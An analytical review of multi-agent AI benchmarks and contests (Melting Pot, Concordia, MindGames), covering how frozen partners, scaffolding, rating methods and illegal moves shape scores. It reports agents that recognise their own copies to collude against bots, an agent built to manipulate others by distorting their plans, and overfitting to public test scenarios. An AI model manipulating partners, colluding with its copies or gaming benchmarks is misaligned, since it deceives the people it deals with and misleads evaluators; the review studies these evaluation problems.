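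The 2021 bots were made with A3C, V-MPO or the puppet method. The algorithms under evaluation were A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, with a prosocial version of each. A3C and V-MPO therefore produced both bots and tested agents, while OPRE, the only one of the three designed specifically for games with several agents, produced only tested agents.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. They updated A3C and renamed it ACB. Many of the new version's bots are ACB agents, and they also evaluated ACB itself, again alongside V-MPO and OPRE.

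Even with the overlap, Melting Pot doesn't test agents with their peers, because the bots trained separately, often for different rewards, and stay the same whichever agent is tested. But an ACB bot may be more familiar to an ACB agent than to an agent trained by another method. Some of the Hanabi agents also did much better with partners trained by their own method.

We can't tell from the rankings whether the overlap helped. In 2021, A3C had made bots for many more scenarios than V-MPO but ranked below both V-MPO and OPRE on average. In 2022, ACB came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was PopArt, a component that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and A3C did not. The scenarios and computing set-up also changed between the two years. Separating these causes would require bots made by an unrelated method.

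### Results with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Agents sometimes scored far lower with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. In Territory: Rooms, nine players begin in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls. They can also break into one another's rooms and permanently remove their neighbours from the game. A3C agents averaged 236.3 with others from their own training group, but a single A3C agent among eight aggressive bots averaged 27.3. OPRE fell further, from 220.3 to 6.2. The exploiter got 273.4 in the same scenario, so an agent that knew how to deal with those bots could still earn a high reward.

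Pure Coordination resembles the lever game, in which agents from separate training runs each had their own favourite lever. Players collect items of three colours and earn a reward when they meet someone with the same colour. A3C agents averaged 4.4 when playing among themselves. When a single A3C agent joined a group of bots that all preferred one colour, it averaged 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the colour. Exploiters scored between 3.2 and 3.7.

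Changing the partners could also reverse a ranking. In an eight-player prisoner's dilemma with familiar partners, prosocial OPRE agents averaged 22.8 and ordinary OPRE agents averaged 7.1. When a single agent joined seven bots that always cooperate, the prosocial agent averaged 5.5 and the ordinary one averaged 28.2.

Leibo and colleagues attribute such falls to prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which leaves them open to exploitation. That can't be the reason here, because the bots were cooperating too. The fall fits better with another problem the paper mentions, that an agent receiving the group's average reward is rewarded even when it does very little, so it may never learn to earn anything by itself.

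The ordinary agent's 28.2 also shows that the score rewards exploiting the cooperators, which is the scenario's stated objective for a rational visitor. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' rewards as a secondary measure. On average, the bots did better with prosocial visitors.

Across the whole suite, ordinary agents outperformed prosocial ones in both versions, although only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. None of the algorithms in the 2022 evaluation did much better than random play in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors or Paintball: Capture the Flag.

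To average results from different games, both papers rescale each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. An agent's rescaled score can therefore depend slightly on which other agents are tested, even though the partners are frozen. The random agent usually sets the bottom of the scale and the exploiter the top, but with the suspicious reciprocators in Clean Up, prosocial V-MPO beat the exploiter and set the top. Ordinary V-MPO's rescaled score there is 0.17, and it would be 0.19 without prosocial V-MPO in the comparison.

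A bad reference agent can distort results more. In the game Coins, the random agent scored so poorly that every algorithm looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. In a cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of skilled bots.

### The 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest, held with the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, attracted more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as promoting "cooperative intelligence", defined as achieving one's goals in ways that also benefit others. Entrants submitted agents for four substrates: Clean Up, Territory: Rooms, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Allelopathic Harvest, in which players have to settle on which colour of berry to plant.

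Entrants could study 22 public scenarios and use them for anything, including training. One team trained with the public bots and found that it didn't help much. The organisers kept another 51 scenarios secret. For ten days, teams could submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the secret scenarios and make changes. The final ranking used all 51, with 80 episodes each. Teams had therefore already received some feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test, though they never saw its bots.

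Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best of the published Melting Pot 2.0 results used as baselines. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its agents' rules by hand for each game instead of training the agents. Several other leading teams used reinforcement learning.

Much of the winner's code dealt with telling its own agents from the bots. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in Territory: Rooms began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam that claims walls, and treated any neighbour that didn't follow the routine as a bot. Agents that met later fired the beam once as a greeting. Since there were only eight other players, any player seen firing it more than eight times had to be a bot. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest went to eat. The cleaners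 also left for the orchard when they saw enough other players in the river.

At least two other leading teams used similar signals. The Southampton programs had also signaled with their opening moves in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partners were other entrants. Freezing the partners didn't prevent signaling in Melting Pot, because most scenarios have several focal players and the score is their average. Recognition would be useless in scenarios with a single focal player, but those can't test a group's cohesion.

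Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams were often not very cooperative and left the bots with low scores, especially when the teams' agents followed handwritten rules. In one recorded episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only bot from the game and then shared the territory. The top two teams also did very well in some games and badly in others.

The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, used more than one measure of welfare and made the secret scenarios less like the public ones. They had expected entrants to train their agents and hadn't allowed for handwritten rules that treat bots differently from teammates.

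In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results. They labelled each scenario by the cooperative abilities it required and used a statistical model to estimate those abilities for each submission. The leading submissions were more likely to score well where no such ability was needed, while some lower-ranked ones appeared to be better at cooperating. The estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. Still, the pattern matches what the organisers saw in the recordings and suggests that first place was poor evidence of cooperative intelligence.

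The organisers' next contest used language-model agents and a different platform, Concordia.

### Melting Pot in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the suite, though not always to test agents with unfamiliar partners. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) presents a training method and tests it with unfamiliar partners in five of the games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also uses the scenarios, with pre-trained teammates. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) tests a method for working with a partner that is often out of sight. One of its three benchmarks is a Melting Pot substrate, where the method had the highest average of those compared.

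Other papers use only Melting Pot's games, without its test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) explicitly leaves them out because it studies cooperation within a trained team. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to check whether an agent's behaviour reveals which of ten personalities it was assigned. In one of them, Clean Up, the top guess was right 69% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

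*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) compares how well several algorithms learn. In each of the three games it reports in detail, the best algorithm gets 100% and the worst 0%, so the algorithms being compared apparently set the ends of the scale. A high "Melting Pot score" in a recent paper may therefore not measure how well agents do with unfamiliar partners, and two such scores may not be on the same scale.

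### Repeatable scores and ageing partners

When the frozen partners are used as intended, a developer in 2026 can run an algorithm against the bots of 2022 and compare its raw rewards with the published ones, without needing other entrants as a tournament would. All 23 finalists in the contest faced the same 51 scenarios, so a difference between two teams' scores can't come from one having met easier partners.

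This works only as long as the scenarios stay the same. According to the published descriptions, a Clean Up bot needed one other cleaner before it would help in 2021 but two in 2022, and bots that took turns went from switching every 250 steps to every 200. The scenarios kept the same numbers and nearly the same names, but scores from the two versions come from different tests.

Freezing the bots also gives developers a fixed target, and training against it can raise scores a lot. In Territory: Rooms, the exploiter, which had trained this way, scored ten times as much as an A3C agent that had never met the bots. Because the suite is public, only researchers' honesty keeps them from training in the scenarios. Keeping scenarios secret offers better protection, but only until they are released, and the contest organisers planned to publish all 51.

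The bots are also getting old. They are small networks from 2021 and 2022, so a focal agent that copes with them may still fail with partners that plan further ahead or use language. Leibo and colleagues expected the suite to keep up by turning newer agents into bots. Each update makes the test more relevant, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the organiser keeps the old scenarios and reports both results.

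New bots made by the same process would still reflect their designers' ideas about which behaviour matters. An organiser can partly avoid this by freezing agents that other people built, as the MindGames contest did with some of its submissions.

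## The Concordia contest, where finalists were tested together

Entrants in the NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest, the successor to the Melting Pot contest, built language-model agents that talk, bargain and make promises. The agents first played with scripted partners designed by the organisers. The best submissions then played with one another, and this second round decided the winner.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, publish rankings from both rounds, so readers can see how an agent's ranking changed when its partners changed. They extend Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which requires an agent to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, by requiring it to do so with a wide range of partners too.

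### An episode of haggling

Concordia is a software library from Google DeepMind with a structure borrowed from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons. As *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) explains, each agent describes in words what it intends to do, and a *game master* decides what happens. The game master combines ordinary code with calls to a language model. It also tells the agents what they can observe and can keep track of quantities such as each agent's money.

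In the contest environment called Haggling, two to four fruit merchants bargain over several rounds. An episode goes roughly like this:

1. Each agent receives a character with memories, a personality and a place in society. The entrant doesn't know the character in advance, so the same code has to work for any merchant.
2. The game master tells the agent what is going on, for example that a customer has noticed bruises on the apples.
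3. The agent's components each add something, such as a relevant memory or the language model's answer to a question about the situation. One component then combines all of this into a single action, usually something to say.
4. The game master works out the result and tells the other merchants what they can see or hear of it. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the bargaining ends.
5. A language model turns the outcome into a score, using rules specific to the environment.

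Smith and colleagues quote one submission playing a seller called Maeve. Maeve admits that her apples are bruised, says they cost her two coins each and asks for one and a half. When the buyer, Linnea, suggests one coin, Maeve comes down to one and a quarter. A summary that a language model wrote afterwards praises her flexibility and the "pragmatic agreement" at the end.

If Maeve really paid two coins, she would lose three-quarters of a coin on every apple at that price. She may have been bluffing, or the language model may have made up the cost. Selling at a loss could also make sense if unsold apples are worth nothing. The paper doesn't give Haggling's payoff formula, so it's unclear whether this was skilful cooperation or a mistake.

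### Five environments and fourteen new scenarios

The contest had five environments. Before it began, the designers labelled each with the abilities they expected it to require.

| Environment | Situation | Abilities required, according to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
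| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

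During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the organisers had kept secret. They were new versions of the same five environments, set in other times and places, with different numbers of players and unfamiliar partners. As in Melting Pot, copies of the focal agent were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

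Several entrants said their agents did much better in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the entrants may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, even though they knew that new ones were coming.

### Partners that make cooperation worthwhile

To design the scripted partners, the organisers first classed the possible strategies in each environment as cooperative or uncooperative. They then wrote partners based on familiar human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. They chose combinations of environment and partners in which a focal agent should do well only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. In the strike, for example, a worker earns more that day by staying at work, but everyone benefits if enough workers walk out.

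The designers' general protocol scores an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating, which measures cooperation without comparing how much different characters value an outcome. The contest instead scored the focal agent on its own returns, and the organisers relied on the scenarios to reward cooperation.

Some scenarios in the final evaluation included uncooperative partners to test whether agents could protect themselves. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. A high score is better evidence of cooperation here than in Melting Pot, but an agent could still have earned part of it by exploiting a partner.

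This approach required the organisers to decide what cooperation looks like, so an agent that found a good arrangement they hadn't thought of might get no credit. The second round could include behaviour that wasn't on their list, because other people had written the partners.

### One language model under every agent

Entrants didn't choose their agents' language model. Every submission used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, and entrants wrote only the *scaffolding*, the code around the model. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

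π = LLM(f(o))

where o is what the agent observes and f is the scaffolding. The scaffolding can store memories, do arithmetic, rewrite the observation or ask the model several questions before it acts. The organisers limited the number of calls to the model at each step. They also allowed each participant only one entry, which would have ruled out Southampton's 112 programs.

All teams used the same model, so none could win by paying for a better one. This also makes the results easier to interpret, since a difference in models can't be the reason one submission beat another.

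The submissions took different approaches. The winning agent, Taehun Cha's taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit. One agent gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picked the action with the smallest expected loss. MegaMind kept a set of "expert" personalities and chose the one that seemed best suited to its opponents. Another, peace_agent, tried to manipulate the other players by repeating their stated plans back to them with small changes.

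At least two submissions looked for players like themselves, as the leading teams had done in the Melting Pot contest. Secret AIgent tried to detect its clones and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy when it found potential colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd in the first round, so recognition didn't bring the success it had brought in Melting Pot. It could still be useful in a language game, since other parts of these agents may have been weak.

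### Results with the designers' partners

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith and colleagues scaled all scores from 0, the lowest theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Unlike Melting Pot's rescaled scores, these don't depend on which other agents took the test. The average score was 0.426. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but scored below 0.5 in most.

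The organisers also ran a simple baseline called rational_agent, which ranked 16th of 26. Fifteen submissions had higher ratings, which matches the count on the organisers' results page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*. Only five submissions beat the baseline by a statistically clear margin, and most of the others were either about as good or clearly worse.

Smith and colleagues used the ability labels to investigate why. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. They then estimated each agent's ability profile. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

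These estimates rest on only five environments, and the labels overlap a lot. Persuasion applies to every environment except Haggling, so an agent that seems persuasive may just be good at the other four. Convention following applies only to Reality Show and coordination only to Pub Coordination, so it is hard to tell either ability from skill at that one game. For some agents, the profiles also predicted scores on unseen data less well than the agent's average did.

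Some failures had more to do with Gemma 2 than with social ability. Agents lost track of their goals, and entrants complained that an agent would say one thing and then do another. Gemma 2 was already a small model when the contest took place, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* tested 19 current models, each with the same language-model partners. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 when allowed more reasoning. These scores can't be compared with Concordia's 0.426 because they come from a different test.

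### How the order changed in the final round

In the second round, the finalists' own agents replaced the partners in the resident and visitor scenarios. The paper reports five finalists in some places and six in others. Its appendix tables list six agents, but one is the baseline, rational_agent. The other five are the top submissions by Elo rating and match the three winners and two honourable mentions on the results page. The sixth-placed submission, larg_best_option_agent, isn't in the tables.

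Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo and by three voting methods that treat results as ballots. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive head-to-head results first and skips any that contradict them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or weighted mix of agents, that no rival beats on average, then removes it and repeats. The methods can disagree because they use different parts of the same results.

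The table gives each agent's position before the final round (out of 26) and after it (out of six). An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Iterative Maximal Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 → 1 | 2= → 1 | 8 → 1 | 4 → 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 5 → 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 5 → 3 | 6 → 3 |
| super_agent | 3 → 4 | 6 → 5 | 1= → 5 | 2 → 5 |
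| MegaMind | 1 → 6 | 1 → 4 | 1= → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 → 5 | 14= → 6 | 14 → 6 | 15= → 6 |

In the first round, when the partners were scripted, MegaMind was first or tied for first by all four methods. With the finalists as partners, it came fourth by three methods and last by Elo, behind the baseline. According to the paper's text, taehun_cgcal was never in the top five before the final round, but in the paper's tables it was in the top five by every method in this comparison except Ranked Pairs. A fifth, experimental method ranked it 13th.

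After the final round, all four methods agreed on the top three agents and disagreed only about the bottom three. The Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each agent beat every agent below it.

Elo ratings from the two rounds can't be compared directly, because they average 1500 in both and the second pool was much stronger. The baseline rational_agent played in both rounds, so it can serve as a rough reference point. The winner, Taehun_cgcal, went from 1564 to 1561, but its lead over rational_agent grew from 87 points before the final round to 102 afterwards. The second- and third-placed agents kept most of their leads, which went from 100 points to 79 and from 85 to 74. But super_agent's lead shrank from 89 points to 17, and MegaMind went from 111 points above rational_agent to 26 below it.

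MegaMind's design suggests an explanation, though nobody has tested it. Scripted partners with a few distinct strategies might be easy to match with the right "expert", while the finalists' behaviour might be harder to classify.

The order may also have changed by chance. The top seven submissions in the first round were within 35 Elo points of one another, and a 35-point lead means an expected score of only 0.55. The leader of such a close field was probably a little lucky, so it would be likely to slip in any second round. The paper gives no raw scores or margins of error for the final round, so readers can't tell how much of the change was due to the partners. To find out, the organisers could run the five finalists again with the scripted partners, in the same scenarios as the final round.

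### What a pool built on one model leaves out

The peer partners in Concordia all used the same language model, so they could differ only in their scaffolding. Entrants also watched the public leaderboard and adjusted their agents to match what seemed to be working, which probably made the agents more alike. Some teams gave their agents misleading names to keep others from guessing their strategies.

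Models can differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies played competitive games such as matching pennies in much the same way, close to the game-theoretic solution. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The four leading Anthropic models were all between 69% and 71.5%. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or generation.

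A pool built entirely on Gemma 2 lacks that variation, except where scaffolding can reproduce it. The agents may also share weaknesses. If one agent believes peace_agent when it repeats a distorted version of that agent's plan, the others may well do the same, and the trick could be mistaken for a general social skill.

Scaffolding can still make a large difference, especially with weaker models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models negotiation exercises from a business school course, with and without scaffolding that plans each round and tracks the other side's preferences. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiating with each other achieved 75% of the greatest possible joint gain without the scaffolding and 86% with it, while two copies of GPT-5 went from 96% to 97%. Gemma 2 9B is a small model, so entrants probably had a lot of room to improve its play.

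But agents can get better results without behaving in more varied ways. The eight models that Zhu and colleagues feature ranged from 75% to 96% without scaffolding and from 86% to 97% with it, so the gap between best and worst nearly halved. These models all used the same scaffolding, whereas the Concordia entrants each wrote their own. Even so, if every team fixes the same obvious faults in the same model, their agents may become more similar as they improve.

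Because the organisers kept the model separate from the scaffolding, they could run the same 25 submissions on other models and use those agents as partners too. The focal agents could all stay on one model to keep the comparison between entrants fair. Smith and colleagues report results with only one model, citing the cost of computing.

### What a pool of finalists leaves out

The final round resembles one step of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' certification procedure. Concordia's first level was biased because most of its partners gave agents a reason to cooperate. This made exploiters less likely to fill the next level, but it also meant that the finalists had few exploiters to deal with.

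The baseline was the only weak agent in the final round. A pool like this can misrepresent how an agent does with ordinary partners, and the direction of the error depends on the game. In competitive games, strong opponents lower an agent's score. *SocialGym* (2026) gives an example from Werewolf, a game in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players before being identified. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against a pool of models but only 37% when a copy of itself played the other side.

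In cooperative games, strong partners raise everyone's score. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams in Hanabi. Teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, although the evidence is preliminary. A good player with weak teammates would therefore look worse than the same player among finalists.

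Weak partners wouldn't affect the ranking if they lowered every finalist's score by the same amount, but some agents may be better than others at explaining a plan a second time, or at noticing that a partner hasn't done what it promised. The scripted partners in the first round included stubborn and uncooperative ones, which pose a different problem from partners that try to help but keep making mistakes.

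The organisers already had 20 other submissions, including many that were no better than the baseline. Adding a few of them as partners in the final round would have required only more calls to the language model, not new design work.

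## MindGames, where 944 submitted agents were tested together

Concordia's finalists met almost no weak partners. Agents in the MindGames Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, met so many that they often won or lost because another player made an illegal move.

Entrants submitted language-model agents for four games that require a player to work out what others know and intend. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* lists modelling beliefs, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty among the abilities the contest set out to test. Yao (2025), in *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)*, told prospective entrants "This isn't a benchmark" and said their agents would face other teams' agents in live matches. The partners were therefore also agents under evaluation, except for some baselines that the organisers added.

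Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, about 12 per team, and these agents played 29,571 games. Many were versions of one another. For example, one team, In2AI, submitted seven of the top ten agents in the final Blotto ranking for agents of any size. The partners were therefore less varied than their number suggests, as in Axelrod's second tournament.

### The four games

- *Colonel Blotto* has two players and nine rounds. In each round, both players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever takes more fields wins the round.
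- The *three-player prisoner's dilemma* lasts five rounds. The players talk, then each decides separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two.
- *Codenames* has two teams of two. One member of each team, the spymaster, knows which of the 25 words on the board belong to the team and gives a one-word clue. The other member guesses. Guessing the "assassin" word loses the game at once.
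- *Secret Mafia* has six players. Two are Mafia and know each other, and the others are a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. The Mafia choose a victim each night, and the survivors talk and vote somebody out each day. The villagers win if they eliminate both Mafia, and the Mafia win once they are at least as numerous as the rest.

The dilemma used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but only the player or players with the highest total won the game. With two players, this rule would favour always-defect, but a third player changes that. If always-defect plays five rounds against each of two tit-for-tat players, it gets 9 points from each match, for a total of 18. Each tit-for-tat player gets 4 points against always-defect and 15 against the other tit-for-tat player, so both win with 19.

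### From the open ladder to the final stage

The contest began with an open ladder that ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025. Teams could submit and replace agents at any time. Software matched whichever agents were waiting and updated their TrueSkill ratings after each game. To qualify for the final stage, an agent had to play at least 15 games of Mafia, or ten of each of the other three games, in the last two weeks.

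The organisers kept baseline agents online at all times so that matches kept running on the ladder, but this let agents inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak baselines.

For the final stage, from October 24 to November 10, the organisers froze the qualified teams' submissions, reset all ratings and matched entrants mainly against one another. They required at least 50 games of Mafia and 30 of every other game. The *Efficient* division admitted only open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the organisers ran these agents themselves over three days. The *Unlimited* division allowed any model. Its teams connected their agents over two weekends, and baselines with fixed ratings stayed in the pool.

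The final pools were far smaller than 944. The Efficient rankings list five agents for Blotto, the dilemma and Codenames, and seven for Mafia. The organisers consider pools of this size too small for stable ratings and recommend more than 15 active agents.

### How another agent's mistake becomes a win

In their analysis of the results, published in May 2026, the organisers describe an *error-survival confound*. An agent can rise in the rankings by staying in the game while others drop out through illegal moves, whether or not it plays well. In Mafia, this can happen as follows:

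1. On the first night, the Mafia kill a villager. Two Mafia and three other players remain.
2. During the next vote, one of the three gives an answer that the software can't read. The software lets it try again.
3. It makes another invalid move, and the software eliminates it.
4. Two Mafia now face two other players, so the Mafia win.

Both Mafia agents' ratings go up, although neither had to deceive anyone. The two surviving villagers lose rating points without having done anything wrong.

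How often this sort of thing happens depends on the game and on how the software treats illegal moves.

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with an error | Treatment of illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The software enters "cooperate" instead |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then the player loses |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
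| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the software corrects invalid moves by the doctor or detective |

Agents had been even less reliable on the open ladder, where 85.4% of Codenames games and 77.9% of Mafia games contained an error. The errors were often elementary, such as spymasters giving away words on the board or doctors trying to protect dead players.

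The 0% for the dilemma doesn't show that every agent followed the rules. When an agent wrote nonsense, the game treated it as cooperation, so any partner that defected got 5 points. Those points also rewarded the partner for another agent's incompetence, but the error count doesn't include these cases. The released data include the agents' original replies, so researchers could check how often this happened.

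Illegal moves also distort results in games with no social element. In *ChessArena* (2025), several models, including GPT-4.1, lost many chess games by forfeit even when they had a list of legal moves.

### Wins by forfeit in Blotto and Codenames

The organisers didn't recalculate their rankings without the failed games, so they don't say which agents would have moved up or down. Their tables contain enough detail to partly work this out.

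In the Efficient division, team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 Blotto games, 71 of them to team Corleone's agent. Corleone's agent won 73 of its 183 games, but only two of the 112 that ended normally. With the forfeits included, its win rate of 39.9% doesn't look much worse than the 48.1% of RLGaming, the team ranked just above it, which won only three games by forfeit.

The ratings were less misleading than the win rates. Beating a very weak opponent raises a TrueSkill rating only a little, and Corleone was rated 17.4, far below RLGaming's 29.8. But this protection depends on whether the opponent's rating reflects how often it fails. A rating also can't show whether the winner would have won a proper game.

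In Codenames, an agent can lose because its teammate breaks the rules. Suppose four agents are equally good at the game, except that one sometimes gives illegal clues. When it does, it and its teammate lose to the other two. With random seating, each careful agent wins two-thirds of these games and the careless one wins none, so the ratings will show a large gap between agents that differ only in how well they follow the rules.

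The organisers' tables label other agents' errors as opponents' errors, but the Codenames figures must also include teammates' errors. The five Efficient agents played 74 games among themselves, and 43 ended with an illegal clue. The agent at fault had two opponents in each of those games, so counting only opponents' errors would give a total of 86. The table's total is 129, or three for every illegal clue, which matches two opponents and one teammate.

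Of the 69 Codenames games that In2AI's agent played, 34 ended because another agent gave an illegal clue. If teammates gave a third of those clues, In2AI's agent won about 16 of its 31 error-free games, or 53%. By the same estimate, the STARS agent won 12 of 28, or 43%. The gap between their overall win rates, 56.5% and 40.6%, is wider because the STARS agent lost 17 games through its own illegal clues.

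This didn't change the order of the Efficient division's combined ranking, which was based on the average of each agent's ratings in the three games. Without Codenames, all five agents stay in the same order, with In2AI first and STARS second.

### One unreliable agent in Mafia

In Mafia, the leading Efficient agents played almost no games without an error.

| Team | Rating | Win rate | Games | Games with own error | Games with another agent's error |
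|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 73.1% | 130 | 4 | 129 |
| Tungsten | 23.8 | 64.4% | 132 | 10 | 131 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 46.2% | 106 | 0 | 105 |
| Phoebus | 12.5 | 48.4% | 122 | 11 | 121 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 6.1 | 13.6% | 132 | 111 | 92 |

The entry from Order of the Phoenix caused much of the trouble, making errors in 111 of its 132 games. The other agents could rarely avoid it because there were only seven agents for six seats.

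Most errors were invalid moves by a doctor or detective, which the software corrected without stopping play. But about half of RLGaming's games ended early because of a more serious error, which another agent made in 61 cases. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so there was little time for persuasion or deduction.

The organisers conclude that the Mafia ranking mostly measures how well agents survive other agents' failures. That explains why Order of the Phoenix did so badly, but not how the four agents above it ranked. Odyssean made no errors and won 46.2% of its games, while RLGaming made four and won 73.1%. Each played more than 100 games, so the difference is too large to be ordinary luck. RLGaming may have played better, or it may have been better at exploiting games in which another agent had already failed. Telling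 which is true would require a set of games without errors, and these agents played hardly any.

When another player drops out at random, this is more likely to help a Mafia member than a villager, because a Mafia member has only one teammate among the other five players and a villager has three. This may partly explain why agents won more often as Mafia than in their other roles. Another reason is that villagers have the harder job. In RLGaming's own tests of its Unlimited agent, improvements raised the villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while the Mafia's win rate stayed at or above 88%.

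The organisers recommend reporting results separately for each role. *Game Arena* (2026) does this for Werewolf, a game closely related to Mafia, with estimates from about 31,000 games, whereas MindGames had only 882 Mafia games in its final stage.

The organisers suggest two warning signs that failures have distorted a ranking: errors occur in more than about 30% of games, and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. Both are sensible to check, but the organisers chose the thresholds to fit their own four games and haven't tested them on others.

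### When the metrics disagreed

Order of the Phoenix had the lowest win rate of the seven Efficient Mafia agents but ranked fifth by rating, just ahead of Corleone, which won 32.9% of its games. Their ratings, 6.1 and 5.4, have uncertainties of about 3 and 4 points, so they are too close to rank one agent above the other. In the Unlimited division, awu_v1 had the third-highest win rate among the top ten, 77.4%, but ranked eighth by rating. A rating depends on whom an agent played as well as how often it won, so we can expect some disagreement between ratings and win rates.

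The organisers also compared ratings with total reward, the sum of an agent's results over all its games. In the three games other than Mafia, total rewards ranged from about −120 to +170 and ratings from roughly 0 to 50. In Mafia, the Efficient agents had higher ratings than the Unlimited agents but lower total rewards, which were near zero. The organisers attribute this partly to matches between similarly rated agents and partly to wins that came from other agents' failures.

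The comparison has problems because total reward depends on how many games an agent played, and the near-zero totals don't fit the published win rates. If a win scored +1 and a loss −1, RLGaming's 95 wins and 35 losses would give it +60. The organisers don't explain the difference.

### Why the two divisions' ratings don't compare

The best Unlimited Mafia agent, Revac_8, won 82.7% of its games and had a rating of 13.9. RLGaming's Efficient agent won a smaller share of its games but had almost twice the rating. Lower in the rankings, an Efficient agent that won 20.6% of its games had a rating of 5.2, while an Unlimited agent built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 50.6% and had a rating of −3.7.

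None of this shows that the Efficient agents were better, because each rating is relative to its pool and the two divisions had different pools. The Unlimited pool also contained baselines with ratings carried over from the open ladder, so its scale depended on those ratings.

Adding a fixed number of points to one division's scores wouldn't make them comparable with the other's, because the difference between the two scales seems to vary by game. In2AI entered the same trained model in both divisions, and its combined score for the three games other than Mafia was 34.2 in the Efficient division and 38.0 in the Unlimited one. This suggests that the Unlimited scale runs a few points higher on those games. In Mafia it probably runs much lower, unless the small models were better players than the large ones. Anchors shared by both pools would have connected the scales.

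In *Revac*, Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) describe how they built the winning Unlimited Mafia agent. It keeps a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused or defended whom, and chooses a tone to suit the situation. They credit this design with "human-level performance in high-stakes social environments", but report no comparison with human players. The organisers published individual error counts only for the Efficient division, so it isn't clear how many of Revac_8's 43 wins came from other agents' mistakes.

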